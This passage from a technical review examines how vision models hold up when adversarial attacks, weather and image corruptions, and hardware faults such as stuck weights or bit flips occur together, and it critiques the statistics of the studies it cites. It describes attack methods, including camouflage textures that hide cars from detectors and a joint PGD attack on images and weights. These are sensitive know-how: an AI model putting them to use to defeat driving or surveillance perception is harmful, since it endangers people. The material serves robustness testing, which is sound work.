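Adjusting all the strengths simultaneously worked less well than adjusting them one at a time. Against the same CIFAR-10 network, the simultaneous attack succeeded on 72% of images, while the one-at-a-time attack succeeded on about 96%, going by the accuracies above. Hsiung and colleagues think that having more variables makes the search harder.

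### What generalized adversarial training gained

Hsiung and colleagues also used the composite attack for training. Their method, *generalized adversarial training*, starts from a network that already resists pixel noise and trains it further on images altered by all six components, with seven gradient steps per component. The table gives the accuracy of three ImageNet networks, all ResNet-50.

| Training | Clean | Hue | Hue and saturation | All but pixel noise | All six |
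|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 50.9% | 45.8% | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Against pixel noise | 62.4% | 38.1% | 33.9% | 9.0% | 2.8% |
| Generalized | 60.0% | 51.0% | 48.2% | 38.9% | 11.8% |

Training against pixel noise left the network less robust to colour changes and rotation than standard training did. Generalized training corrected this but lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points, and the network still failed on 88% of images under the full attack. On CIFAR-10, the best version of generalized training raised accuracy under the full attack from 3.7% to 21.8%, but lowered clean accuracy from 87.0% to 82.1%.

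Optimising the attack during training made the network much more robust. On CIFAR-10, the best network trained on images with randomly chosen colour changes and rotations reached 9.8% accuracy under the full attack. Generalized training of the same architecture reached 20.1% with random attack sequences and 21.9% with optimised ones.

*CARBEN*, a companion paper by the same group (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022), provides an interactive demonstration and a leaderboard. The leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack (a standard set of strong attacks within a pixel budget), under the five other components together, and under all six. These figures allow a rough test of whether AutoAttack and the other components interact. The last column gives the multiplicative prediction for all six from the two separate results.

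| Model | Clean | AutoAttack | Five components | All six | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, generalized training | 85.4% | 41.9% | 70.3% | 21.7% | 34.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 100 million extra synthetic images | 88.7% | 66.1% | 17.4% | 4.9% | 12.9% |
| ImageNet, generalized training | 60.0% | 20.9% | 36.2% | 11.7% | 12.6% |
| ImageNet, trained against pixel noise | 62.4% | 28.9% | 9.0% | 3.1% | 4.1% |

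All four models do worse than predicted, and the gap is widest on CIFAR-10. The comparison probably understates the effect, because AutoAttack is a stronger search than the ten noise steps in the composite attack and so lowers the prediction. On the additive scale, only the first model does worse than predicted, because the predictions for the other three are below zero.

In the leaderboard's ImageNet results, the network given generalized training is 8 points less accurate under AutoAttack than the network trained only against pixel noise.

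Hsiung and colleagues compared how AutoAttack and the composite attack rank the top ten models on RobustBench, a leaderboard for attacks within a pixel budget. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical rankings, was 0.38 for the full composite attack and 0.16 for the version without pixel noise. They conclude that a ranking based on pixel noise alone is biased and incomplete. But ten models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, and a value of 0.38 could easily arise by chance. The top models also have similar scores, which tends to weaken any correlation.

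Dai and colleagues object that CARBEN changes the colour or angle of the whole image, which is weaker than attacks that recolour or move individual pixels. A good composite score may therefore overstate a model's resistance to several attacks at once.

### Corruptions in combination

Natural corruptions also occur together. In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks trained on corruptions one at a time can handle combinations of them. They trained networks on clean images and on images with one of six corruptions: lower contrast, blur, impulse noise, inverted colours, a 90° rotation or a swirl. They tested them on 160 combinations, of which 30 used two corruptions, 40 used three, and 30 each used four, five and six. The images came from CIFAR-10, a set of handwritten characters and a set of faces. The study did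 not include attacks or hardware faults, and each corruption had a fixed severity.

The researchers compared three training methods. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all the training images. Contrastive training also rewards the network for internally representing an image in similar ways under different corruptions. The modular method trains a network on clean images, freezes it, then trains a few extra layers for each corruption to undo that corruption's effect inside the network. For a composition of corruptions, the tester switches on the extra layers for each one.

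With one corruption, ordinary training, contrastive training and the modular method all came close to the accuracy of a network trained and tested on clean images. Accuracy fell with two corruptions but stayed far above chance, and it was still fairly good with three. With five or six, ordinary and contrastive training rarely beat chance. Contrastive training was only slightly better than ordinary training overall. The modular method had the highest average accuracy for almost every number of corruptions on all three datasets, though contrastive training was slightly ahead for pairs of corruptions on faces.

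The modular method's advantage depends on knowing which corruptions are present, which the other methods don't require. Its results also varied a good deal with the random seed. The main comparison uses the one seed of three that Mason and colleagues picked as the most instructive, and with another seed the modular method did much worse on faces.

If each corruption alone leaves accuracy near its ceiling, both the additive and the multiplicative predictions for a pair are also near the ceiling, so the drop from one corruption to two is an interaction on either scale. Lost information can't fully explain this drop. Inverting the colours and rotating by 90° are both fully reversible, but neither ordinary nor contrastive training reached the ceiling on any pair.

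The order of corruptions also matters. Blur smears the specks of impulse noise only if it is applied after the noise. Mason and colleagues note that shrinking a picture and then blurring it imitates a distant object seen through a blurred lens, whereas blurring first imitates an object that is itself blurry. In an attack test, testers look for the most damaging order. In a corruption test, it makes more sense to use the order in which corruptions arise as an image is captured and stored, with fog first, then lens blur, sensor noise and compression.

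Corruptions can also affect two kinds of input at once. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) gave four vision-language models 1,500 questions about images. It degraded the images in five ways, such as blur and JPEG compression, and the questions in five ways, such as typing errors and odd capitalisation, each at four severity levels, which makes 400 combinations per question. In one case, a model correctly answered "black" when either the image was slightly blurred or the question had misread characters, but answered "brown" when both corruptions were present.

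Wan and Wang looked at the questions that a model answered correctly in the clean test and in all 40 tests with a single corruption. For the two Qwen models, 26–29% of these questions failed in at least one combination, although fewer than 0.6% of the individual combined tests failed. Averaging over all combinations therefore makes the models look almost perfect. The worst-case measure, the share of questions that fail at least once, can only grow as testers add combinations, so it is meaningful only alongside the number of combinations tested.

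With 400 attempts per question, some failures could be random, so Wan and Wang reran the failed tests. Only 0.3–0.6% of comparable tests that had passed changed their result, while about 90% of the failed tests failed again, which is more consistent than random errors would be.

### Attacks and corruptions side by side

Many evaluations cover both attacks and corruptions but never apply them to the same input. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) tests medical image classifiers on clean images, five corruptions at three severities, FGSM at four strengths and PGD at the same four strengths, and ranks the models separately under each of these four conditions. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) puts its corruption results in a separate appendix and reports them as the percentage drop from severity 1 to severity 5. This measure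 makes a model look robust if it has already failed at severity 1.

*RESBev* (2026), on perception for driving, goes further towards a common protocol. It calls ten threats corruptions, including PGD attacks, fog, snow, darkness and a crashed camera, and tests each at three severities. None of the ten combines PGD with fog, although a driving system could meet both at once.

These designs can show which single threats a model handles badly. They provide the baseline and single-threat accuracies for a two-by-two test, but not the accuracy under both threats together, so they cannot show whether the threats interact.

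### Why fog weakens an attack computed on a clear image

To test an attack in fog, the tester has to decide whether the adversary took the fog into account. A simple model of fog is

F(x) = t·x + (1 − t)·A

where x is the clear image, t is the share of light that gets through and A is the brightness of the fog. Suppose an adversary paints a pattern on a car, which changes the clear image by δ. The camera then records F(x + δ) = F(x) + t·δ. If half the light gets through, a change of 16 brightness levels reaches the camera as a change of 8.

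Every painted attack loses strength in this way. An attack computed on the clear image has a further disadvantage, because its gradient describes how the model responds to x, and the model receives F(x + δ). An adaptive attack puts the fog inside the search:

maximise L( f( F(x + δ) ), y ) over all permitted δ

Here f is the model and y is the true label. This search covers every permitted pattern, including the one that works best on the clear image, so if it finds the true maximum, its pattern works at least as well in fog as that one.

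Blur illustrates the difference between an attack that ignores the corruption and one optimised through it. Suppose the adversary can add only one of two patterns. On a sharp image, a fine pattern lowers the lead of the correct class by 3 points and a coarse one by 2. Blur removes 90% of the fine pattern's effect and 10% of the coarse one's. An adversary who ignores the blur picks the fine pattern and lowers the lead on the blurred image by 0.3 points, while one who optimises through the blur picks the coarse pattern and lowers it by 1.8.

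This comparison is between two attacks in the same conditions. An attack computed on a clear image may still cause more errors in fog than in clear air, because fog itself also causes errors.

The right test depends on where the adversary acts. An adversary who alters the digital image after the camera records it can compute the attack directly on the foggy image, and the fog does not weaken the change. One who prints a pattern must choose it before knowing the weather, and does best by maximising the average loss over many simulated conditions. In that case, the tester should keep the pattern fixed while varying the weather.

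### Painted cars in simulated weather

Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test in *ALLUDE*. Their system connects a photorealistic game engine to a renderer that passes gradients from the detector back to the texture of a simulated object. In one experiment they sampled 100 configurations of object, weather, camera path, detector and attack algorithm, and they optimised and scored each attack in the same weather. In 14 configurations the detector missed the object even without an attack. The attack succeeded in 40 of the other 86.

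Weather had no statistically significant effect on attack success, while the type of object and the camera path did. This agrees with the reasoning above, since every attack had been adapted to its weather. But with only 86 results across nine weather conditions, fewer than ten per condition on average, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

In a second experiment, Phute and colleagues painted one car with fixed textures and changed the weather. The textures were three published attacks (CAMOU, RAUCA and FCA), one of their own, and a random texture as a control. The table gives the average precision of the detector DETR for some of the conditions. A score of 1 means DETR detected the car reliably, and 0 means the attack hid the car completely.

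| Texture | Clear noon | Night | Light rain | Light fog | Medium fog | Heavy fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal paint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| CAMOU | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FCA | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RAUCA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ALLUDE | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

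The random texture is the most informative row because it serves as a control. It hid the car completely at night and in heavy fog, so the other textures' success in those conditions is not evidence that optimisation helped. Without this control, a tester would have credited CAMOU with a successful attack at night.

FCA and fog interact strongly. Neither light fog alone nor FCA at noon harmed the detector, so both predictions for the combination are 1.00, but the measured score was 0.06. Fog can therefore strengthen a fixed attack even though it dilutes the pattern, perhaps because it also weakens the other features that identify a car. The result covers one car, one detector and one camera position, and the almost all-or-nothing scores suggest that small changes to the scene could alter them.

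Camera movement made the textures fail more reliably than weather did. ALLUDE's own texture hid the car in all nine weather conditions when the camera was fixed. When the camera flew over the car or circled it at noon, the detection score rose to between 0.76 and 0.95. The random texture did at least as well, with scores between 0.64 and 0.95.

Other studies disagree about whether bad weather helps an attacker. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested printed patches against pedestrian detectors in five simulated conditions, and the attack was most successful in foggy rain and on a clear night, at 79.17% in both. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), however, found that fog and rain can obscure the features its vehicle camouflage depends on. In that study, fog also lowered the detection score of an unpainted car to 79.01, compared with 90 or more in the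 other four conditions. Both effects are plausible, since fog hides both the pattern and the object. A success rate that counts every missed object doesn't separate these effects, so the tester also needs the detection rate in the same weather without the attack.

### Patches with noise or weather on top

In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) placed ten existing adversarial patches on ImageNet images and then added Gaussian, shot or impulse noise to the whole image. They did not recompute the patches for the noise. ResNet-50's accuracy was 82.7% on clean images, 60.9% with a patch, and 19.7% with a patch and Gaussian noise. A vision transformer, ViT-B/16, lost much less accuracy, scoring 85.1%, 82.7% and 68.2% in the same three conditions. The patches also transferred to object detectors. YOLO-v8's mean average precision fell from 36.7 to 33.4 with a patch and to 15.9 with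 a patch and noise.

Kumar and Agarwal conclude that noise amplifies the effect of the patches, but their accuracy tables don't establish this because they omit accuracy under noise alone. If ResNet-50 scored 26.7% with Gaussian noise and no patch, multiplying the separate effects of noise and patch would predict the combined result exactly, with no amplification. If the effects are added instead, the corresponding noise-only accuracy is 41.5%.

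Their attack success rates are better evidence. For ResNet-50 with a patch, the success rate was 7.0%, compared with an error rate of 39%, presumably because it counts only images that the model assigned to the patch's target class. With Gaussian noise added, the success rate rose to 27.7%. Noise alone would seldom lead a model to that class, so the noise probably made the patches more effective.

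All four results come from *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026). Woo and Lee placed patches on the roofs of cars in aerial images, then applied simulated weather, such as rain, snow or fog, to the whole image. They included this weather when training one patch but not the other. The scores are the detector's mean average precision.

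| Patch on the roof | No added weather | Simulated weather |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 34.2% |
| Random pattern | 20.0% | 16.5% |
| Trained without weather | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Trained with weather | 4.1% | 6.4% |

Weather lowered detection when there was no patch or a random one, but slightly raised it when there was an optimised patch. No change in the scale used to measure detection can remove this reversal. It also occurred with the other two patch layouts that Woo and Lee tried, in which the patches lay on the ground around the car. The weather evidently weakened the attack more than it degraded the view of the car.

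Woo and Lee conclude that training patches with weather does not help the attacker, based mainly on the average reduction in the detector's confidence that an object is present. By that measure, the patches trained without weather were stronger in all six comparisons (three layouts, with and without test weather). But the patches trained with weather were stronger in all six by mean average precision, which would matter more to an attacker who wants cars to go undetected. The evidence against weather training is therefore weaker than Woo and Lee suggest.

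The researchers also printed patches and filmed real cars from about 40 metres up. A roof patch cut the detector's confidence in one parked car to about 25% of its normal level in both sun and shade. For another car, it fell to 29% in sun and 20% in shade. The recordings included no rain or fog, so the reversal in the simulated images remains untested outdoors.

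## How are hardware faults tested together with attacks and harsh conditions?

Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by its weights, so an altered image and a faulty weight together can change the result by more than the sum of their separate effects. For example, an input of 3 multiplied by a weight of 2 gives 6. Raising the input by 0.2 adds 0.4, and raising the weight by 0.1 adds 0.3. Raising both gives 3.2 × 2.1 = 6.72, an increase of 0.72 rather than 0.7. The extra 0.02 is the product of the two changes, so it appears only when both are present.

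In *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) calculated how large such errors can become in a whole network. They also tested small networks with an attack that changes the image and the weights together. To their knowledge, nobody had studied simultaneous attacks on both before. The work covers both input and hardware threats, but it models the hardware threats as small changes to many weights rather than as flipped bits.

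### A bound on the combined error

Their worked example is a network with four layers. The adversary may change each pixel value by at most εₓ and each weight in the second layer by at most ε₂. The aim is to limit the change in the *margin*, the difference between the scores of two classes. The calculation needs these quantities:

- Aₖ is the largest total weight feeding any unit of layer k, counting every weight as positive.
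- S is the sum of the first layer's outputs for the unchanged image.
- n is the number of weights feeding each unit of the second layer.
- D is the sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' weights in the last layer.

The error then grows layer by layer.

1. Layer 1 multiplies the pixel changes by its weights, so none of its outputs changes by more than εₓA₁. The activation functions between layers, such as ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero), cannot enlarge a difference.
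2. In layer 2, the weight changes act on the original signal and add an error of at most ε₂S. The changed weights also pass on the error from layer 1. Their total can be as large as A₂ + nε₂, so this part is at most (A₂ + nε₂)εₓA₁.
3. Layer 3 enlarges the error by a factor of at most A₃.
4. Layer 4 converts it into a change of margin, with a factor of at most D.

Multiplying out gives

change in margin ≤ D·A₃·( ε₂S + εₓA₁A₂ + nε₂εₓA₁ )

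The term ε₂S remains if the adversary changes only the weights, and εₓA₁A₂ remains if the adversary changes only the image. The last term contains both budgets, so it is zero if either budget is zero. A companion paper by the same group, *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021), derives the bound for weight changes alone, which contains only the first term.

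The product term can be large. In the network that Tsai and colleagues tested, 128 weights feed each unit of the second layer, so changing each weight by up to ε₂ = 0.01 can add 1.28 to the total weight feeding a unit. If A₂ were 8, a value chosen here for illustration, the image's contribution to the bound would rise by 16%. These increases compound when every layer has a weight budget, so four layers that each enlarge the error by an extra 10% enlarge it by an extra 46% in total.

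If the correct class leads every other class by more than the bound, no attack within the two budgets can change the answer. A smaller lead doesn't guarantee that such an attack exists, because the actual error can be smaller than the bound. Errors of opposite sign can cancel, and ReLU removes some of them. The product term therefore shows that the two threats can reinforce each other, but not that they do so in a particular network.

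The bound is also a poor fit for many hardware faults. A weight stuck at zero changes by its full size, so to cover any such fault in the second layer, ε₂ must equal the layer's largest weight. Then nε₂ is at least as large as A₂, and the product term at least as large as the whole image-only term. A flipped exponent bit can require a far larger budget, even though it changes only one weight.

### A joint attack on images and weights

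For the experiments, Tsai and colleagues extended PGD, the step-by-step attack described earlier, to both targets:

xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + αₓ · sign( ∇ₓ L(Wₜ, xₜ, y) ) )

Wₜ₊₁ = clip( Wₜ + α_w · sign( ∇_W L(Wₜ, xₜ, y) ) )

Clipping keeps the pixel and weight changes within their separate budgets. The attack runs for 100 steps, with a step size of 0.01 for pixels and 0.0005 for weights. Both gradients are computed from the current image and the current weights, so each part of the attack adapts to the other.

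Updating both at once may not be the strongest search. Hsiung and colleagues' composite image attack was weaker when it adjusted all its strengths at once than when it adjusted them in turn. A tester could try both methods and keep the worse result for each image. The tester also has to decide whether the adversary may choose new weight changes for every image. In a deployed system, many images usually pass through the same stored weights, so one set of changes for the whole test set is more realistic. Tsai and colleagues describe the search for a given input and do not specify whether they chose new changes for each image or used one set for all of them.

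They trained networks with four fully connected layers (128, 64, 32 and 10 units) on MNIST and measured accuracy over a grid of image and weight budgets. They plotted the results as contours, with one budget on each axis and lines joining points of equal accuracy. Points along the two axes show tests of a single threat, and points in the interior show tests of both together. They summarised each plot with a single score, the area under the curve.

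The standard network was vulnerable to both image changes and weight changes. Adversarial training with an image budget of 0.09 made the network robust to image changes but less robust to weight changes than the standard network. A network trained to withstand weight changes was only slightly better than the standard one against image changes. When adversarial training also penalized the weight-related part of the bound, the area score rose by about 24%. That score averages over the whole grid, so it can't separate gains against single threats from gains against combinations.

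### Stuck weights and PGD on MNIST

Dangarikar and Merkel modeled faults as weights stuck at zero, which is closer to how real hardware fails. Their network has three convolutional layers, with 32, 64 and 64 filters, and a final layer of ten units. They trained it on clean digits for 10 epochs (passes through the training data), then on a mixture of clean and attacked digits for another 5. They also *pruned* some versions, setting the smallest 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the weights to zero to save memory and computation, and retrained them. They ran the composite test described earlier on each version.

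Without pruning or faults, accuracy was 98.35% on clean digits and 91.17% under PGD with ε = 0.3. With 40% of the weights stuck at zero, these fell to 70.41% and 60.47%. The multiplicative prediction for both threats together is 70.41 × 91.17 / 98.35, or 65.3%. The table repeats this calculation for the pruned networks at the same fault level. Clean accuracy without faults was between 98.3% and 98.4% in every row. The last column includes the standard deviation over five runs.

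| Weights pruned | Faults alone | PGD alone | Predicted for both | Measured for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.41% | 91.17% | 65.3% | 60.47% ± 29.54 |
| 20% | 80.89% | 92.25% | 75.9% | 71.07% ± 10.55 |
| 40% | 93.60% | 91.26% | 86.9% | 81.07% ± 4.67 |
| 60% | 89.10% | 92.32% | 83.6% | 78.95% ± 7.37 |
| 80% | 72.36% | 89.59% | 65.9% | 54.82% ± 17.83 |

The unpruned network did 4.8 points worse than predicted, but its five runs varied far more, with a standard deviation of 29.54 points. Their average has a standard error of 13.2 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 97%. The result is compatible with strong reinforcement, no interaction, or strong protection.

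With 40% pruning, the spread is much smaller and the shortfall is 5.8 points. After also allowing for uncertainty in the prediction, the shortfall is about 2.6 standard errors, which is borderline significant at the 5% level with only five runs. All five networks did worse than both this prediction and the additive one. This suggests that faults and PGD modestly reinforce each other here. The evidence is weaker than five separate experiments would provide, because the pruned versions may come from the same trained networks.

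The existing runs might support a firmer conclusion. Clean and PGD accuracy probably rise and fall together across runs, because a bad fault map damages both. If they moved exactly together in the unpruned network, the interaction would vary by only about one point between runs, and a shortfall of 4.8 points would be clear evidence. Dangarikar and Merkel published averages and standard deviations for each condition but not each run's paired results, so readers can't check this.

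At 80% faults, every version scored between 11% and 13% in every test, close to the 10% expected from guessing, so these results can't show whether the threats interact.

Pruning had no consistent effect on fault tolerance. Dangarikar and Merkel had expected pruned networks to be more fragile, because each remaining weight matters more, but accuracy at 40% faults was highest in the networks with 40% and 60% pruning. The fault rate is the percentage of the remaining weights that are faulty, so at the same rate a heavily pruned network has far fewer faulty weights. The comparison is fair if each memory cell is equally likely to fail.

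### Did the attack account for the faults?

The paper describes measuring accuracy after each increase in faults, but does not specify whether the researchers reran the PGD search on the faulty network. If they reused attacks computed on the fault-free network, an adversary who knew about the faults could do more damage, and the measured 60.47% would overestimate worst-case accuracy.

One result is consistent with the attack inputs having been computed on another network and reused on the faulty one. In the unpruned network with 40% faults, FGSM lowered accuracy to 59.18%, slightly further than PGD did, although PGD is normally the stronger attack on the network it was computed for. But the difference is only 1.3 points, and computing PGD on a faulty network could also make its search less effective.

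How the tester should compute the attack depends on what the adversary knows. An adversary who caused the faults, or can measure their effects, may know the fault map, so the tester should compute the attack on the network with those faults. An adversary who knows only that the hardware is unreliable can maximise the average loss over many possible fault maps, as with unknown weather.

The tester should then measure the result on new fault maps, because reusing the same maps would in effect let the adversary see the faults in advance. An attack computed on the fault-free network represents an adversary who knows nothing about the faults.

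### Does training against attacks weaken fault tolerance?

Dangarikar and Merkel also compared their adversarially trained network with one trained only on clean digits. The adversarially trained network began to lose accuracy at lower fault rates, and the gap became noticeable beyond 20% faults. They suggest that adversarial training moves the boundaries between classes away from the training images and that faults push them back, but they stress that the results don't prove this explanation. Both networks were tested only on clean digits, so the comparison doesn't measure their accuracy under faults and attacks together. The adversarially trained network was also trained for 15 epochs rather than 10, which could account for part of the gap.

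The result agrees with the weight tests of Tsai and colleagues, but both studies used small networks on MNIST. Duddu, Pillai and colleagues (2019), in *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings*, reached the same conclusion on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Their evidence is indirect because they measured fault tolerance by generalisation error, which is accuracy on the training images minus accuracy on the test images. They reason that a network that generalises well spreads its computation over many units, so losing a few matters less. Adversarial training increased the generalisation error, but this is a known side effect of the method, and a network with a high generalisation error could still tolerate stuck weights well.

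Disturbing the weights during training can also help against attacks on the image. In *adversarial weight perturbation*, an existing training method, the trainer first computes attacked images and then changes the weights in the direction that increases the network's error on them. The network learns to classify the images despite both changes. Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, found that on CIFAR-10 this raised accuracy under 20 steps of PGD from 52.3% to 55.5%, measuring each network at its best point in training. A version that disturbs the weights only for images the network already classifies with low loss reached 58.6%.

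However, when Yu and colleagues varied the size of the weight disturbance during training, small disturbances improved robustness to PGD and large ones reduced it. They think large disturbances leave the network less capacity to resist attacks because it must use more to resist weight errors. They ran the PGD tests with intact weights, so the experiment doesn't measure fault tolerance. But it suggests that the trade-off found on MNIST depends on how the network is trained and how large the weight errors are.

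### When noisy hardware resists attacks

Imperfect hardware can also make an attack less effective. Analog in-memory computing chips store weights as physical quantities, such as electrical conductance, and perform multiplications inside the memory. Their results always contain errors, some introduced when the chip is programmed and others varying from one calculation to the next. *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (2024) used one such chip both to compute PGD and one-pixel attacks and to test a network against them. The network was more robust than when both steps ran on an ordinary digital accelerator.

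This result points in the opposite direction from the MNIST results, but the errors are of different kinds. Analog noise slightly disturbs many calculations and changes over time, while a stuck weight is a fixed and often large error.

The noise can make an attack less effective in two ways. It may disrupt a finely tuned image change, which would be real protection, or it may give the adversary unreliable gradients, so that the search misses harmful changes. To tell these apart, a tester can average the gradient over many runs of the chip before each step, which removes much of the random part. The tester can also compute the attack on an exact digital copy and apply it to the chip. If either attack does more damage than the original one, some of the apparent robustness came from a weak search.

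### Random and chosen bit errors

Defending a network against both accidental and deliberate faults in the same memory can be easier than defending it against both faults and image attacks. Stutz and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks in several ways and then let an adversary choose which bits to flip. One method, *weight clipping*, limits the size of every weight during training, so the network has to rely on many weights instead of a few large ones. They also combined clipping with bit flips during training, either random or chosen to do the most damage. The table gives the worst test error they found for each network.

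| Training | No flips | 160 chosen flips | 320 chosen flips | 640 chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.89% | 91.18% | 91.18% | 91.18% |
| Weight clipping | 5.34% | 20.48% | 60.76% | 83.93% |
| Clipping and random flips | 5.42% | 14.66% | 33.86% | 80.36% |
| Clipping and chosen flips | 5.54% | 15.20% | 26.22% | 77.43% |

Training with random flips worked almost as well as training with chosen ones, and slightly better at 160 flips. This surprised the researchers, because training on random image noise generally gives little protection against image attacks. Random flips may have worked so well because there were so many of them in training. At the 2% error rate used for the third row, random errors flipped about 880,000 bits, including some 110,000 of the most significant ones, while the adversary could flip at most 640.

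The result varies between datasets. On MNIST, with 240 chosen bit flips, error was 81% after training with random flips and 42% after training with chosen ones. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, every method failed at 240 flips. The main experiments include no attacks on the images, so they don't show whether networks hardened against bit errors resist PGD better or worse.

### Telling a fault from an attack

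An operator who notices corrupted values inside a network needs to know whether a fault or an attack caused them, because the right response to a faulty chip is a self-test or repair, not rejecting the input and distrusting its source as one would after an attack. In *AI-Based Detection and Classification of Adversarial and Fault-Induced Threats in Split Computing*, Esposito, Magliano and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to tell the two apart. In *split computing*, a device such as a camera runs the first layers of a network and sends the intermediate results, called *feature maps*, to a server that runs the rest. The classifier runs on the server and labels each feature map as clean, damaged by a fault or produced by an attack.

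The researchers used ResNet-50 and 2,500 ImageNet images. For the fault class, they corrupted between 0.4% and 10% of the values in a layer's output, in blocks modeled on how a graphics processor divides its work. For the attack class, they repeatedly altered the image to increase the overall magnitude of the feature map, until the network changed its answer or the attack reached its limit of up to 300 steps. They assumed the attacker knows the layers on the device but can only query the server. After balancing the classes, they had 6,000 feature maps for training, 750 for validation and 750 for testing.

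With feature maps compressed to three channels, the classifier reached an F1 score of 97.84% and increased the number of operations by 31.07%. The F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. With twelve channels, the score was 98.65% and the increase in operations was 34.52%. The published error breakdown for three channels implies a slightly lower F1 score, about 96.8%.

Most errors confused clean maps with attacked ones. The classifier labelled 4.42% of clean maps as attacked and 2.01% of attacked maps as clean. Faults were easier to recognise, perhaps because they changed the maps so much. In the three-channel version, the values in faulty maps had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.70 in clean maps and 0.74 in attacked ones. Milder faults could be much harder to identify.

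The false alarms would also matter more in practice than in a balanced test. If one image in 1,000 were an attack, the classifier would raise about 44 false attack alarms for each real attack it caught. The experiment did not test an adaptive attacker, who would try to evade the classifier by looking for an image that changes the network's answer but whose feature map is still classified as clean.

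The classifier has no class for a fault and an attack together. Each training example had only one cause, so when both are present, the classifier has to choose one label. The operator may then repair the chip and ignore the attack, or the reverse. Replacing the three-way choice with two yes-or-no outputs, one for faults and one for attacks, would let the classifier report both. Esposito and colleagues would then need training and test examples that contain both, because a fault may hide the pattern the classifier uses to recognise an attack.

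### One cause, several threats

Harsh conditions can damage the input and the hardware at the same time. *Dependability of Alternative Computing Paradigms for Machine Learning*, by Bolchini, Bosio and colleagues, lists heat, humidity, vibration and ionising radiation among the stresses on machine-learning chips. *RAPID-DNN* adds unstable supply voltage, ageing, and timing errors in chips that run at too low a voltage or too high a speed. Several of these stresses also affect cameras. Heat increases the charge that builds up in an image sensor without light, which makes pictures noisier. Radiation can leave permanently bright pixels, and vibration blurs the image.

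A common cause changes how often threats coincide, whether or not they interact. Suppose a camera's pictures are noisy 5% of the time and its chip has faults 5% of the time. If these are independent, they coincide 0.25% of the time. If both occur exactly when the device overheats, they coincide 5% of the time, or 20 times as often.

Suppose also that accuracy is 95% in normal operation, 90% with noise, 85% with faults and 60% with both. If noise and faults occur independently, average accuracy falls by 0.8 points, to 94.2%. If overheating causes both, it falls by 1.75 points, to 93.25%. A two-by-two test can't distinguish these cases, because the accuracy in each of the four configurations is the same in both. The tester also needs to know how often each configuration occurs in use.

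Lowering the supply voltage of a chip's fast internal memory can expose the image, the weights and the intermediate results to bit errors, because the memory may hold all three. Stutz and colleagues trained a network with errors in all three, and the table compares it with a network trained with errors in the weights alone.

| Test condition | Trained with errors in weights | Trained with errors in all three |
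|---|---|---|
| No errors | 4.62% | 9.16% |
| 1% of bits wrong in weights | 6.36% | 11.09% |
| 0.5% wrong in the image | 22.40% | 13.80% |
| 0.5% wrong in intermediate results | 19.83% | 13.51% |

Protecting the network against errors in all three places nearly doubled its test error in normal operation and made it worse at handling errors in the weights alone. Each row of the table covers errors in only one place, so the table doesn't show how either network would perform when low voltage affects all three at once.

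When the same condition causes both input noise and hardware faults, a tester can vary that condition directly. For heat, a tester could put the camera and the chip in the same temperature chamber and record accuracy as the temperature rises, so that noise and faults occur in realistic combinations. A simulation can imitate this by raising the noise and fault levels together, based on measurements from the device. To find out whether the two threats interact, the tester also needs runs with noise alone and faults alone, which are easy to simulate but can't be produced by heating both parts together.

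Conditions that change slowly also affect many inputs in a row. A chip that overheats for ten minutes may process thousands of noisy images with the same faulty weights. A test that draws a new fault map for every image would average out errors that a user would experience as one long failure.

Even if an adversary cannot control the weather or temperature, they can wait for harsh conditions before attacking. The tester should therefore measure accuracy under attack in the worst conditions the device is meant to handle, not only in average ones.

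### How often do faults occur?

The fault rates in these experiments are test settings, not estimates of how often deployed hardware fails. Dangarikar and Merkel disabled up to 80% of the active weights, and Esposito and colleagues corrupted up to 10% of a layer's output. Rates this high make the effects easy to measure but probably correspond to a badly damaged device.

Stutz and colleagues came closer to real hardware by using bit error patterns measured on memory chips. One chip had bit error rates of about 0.86% and 2.75% at two reduced voltages, and another had rates of 0.14% and 1.08%. The pattern of bit errors mattered as well as the rate. One of their networks had a test error of 7.58% with the first chip's pattern at the 2.75% rate, and 7.34% with the second chip's pattern at the 1.08% rate. The second chip's bit errors lined up in columns, which can damage the most significant bits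 of many weights at once.

These measurements come from chips that engineers ran below the safe voltage. By definition, the memory has no measured bit errors at the lowest safe voltage, so the measurements can't be used to estimate how often faults occur in normal use. Ordinary error correction would be inadequate at a bit error rate of 1%, because it can repair only one wrong bit in a 64-bit word, and 13.5% of words would contain two or more.

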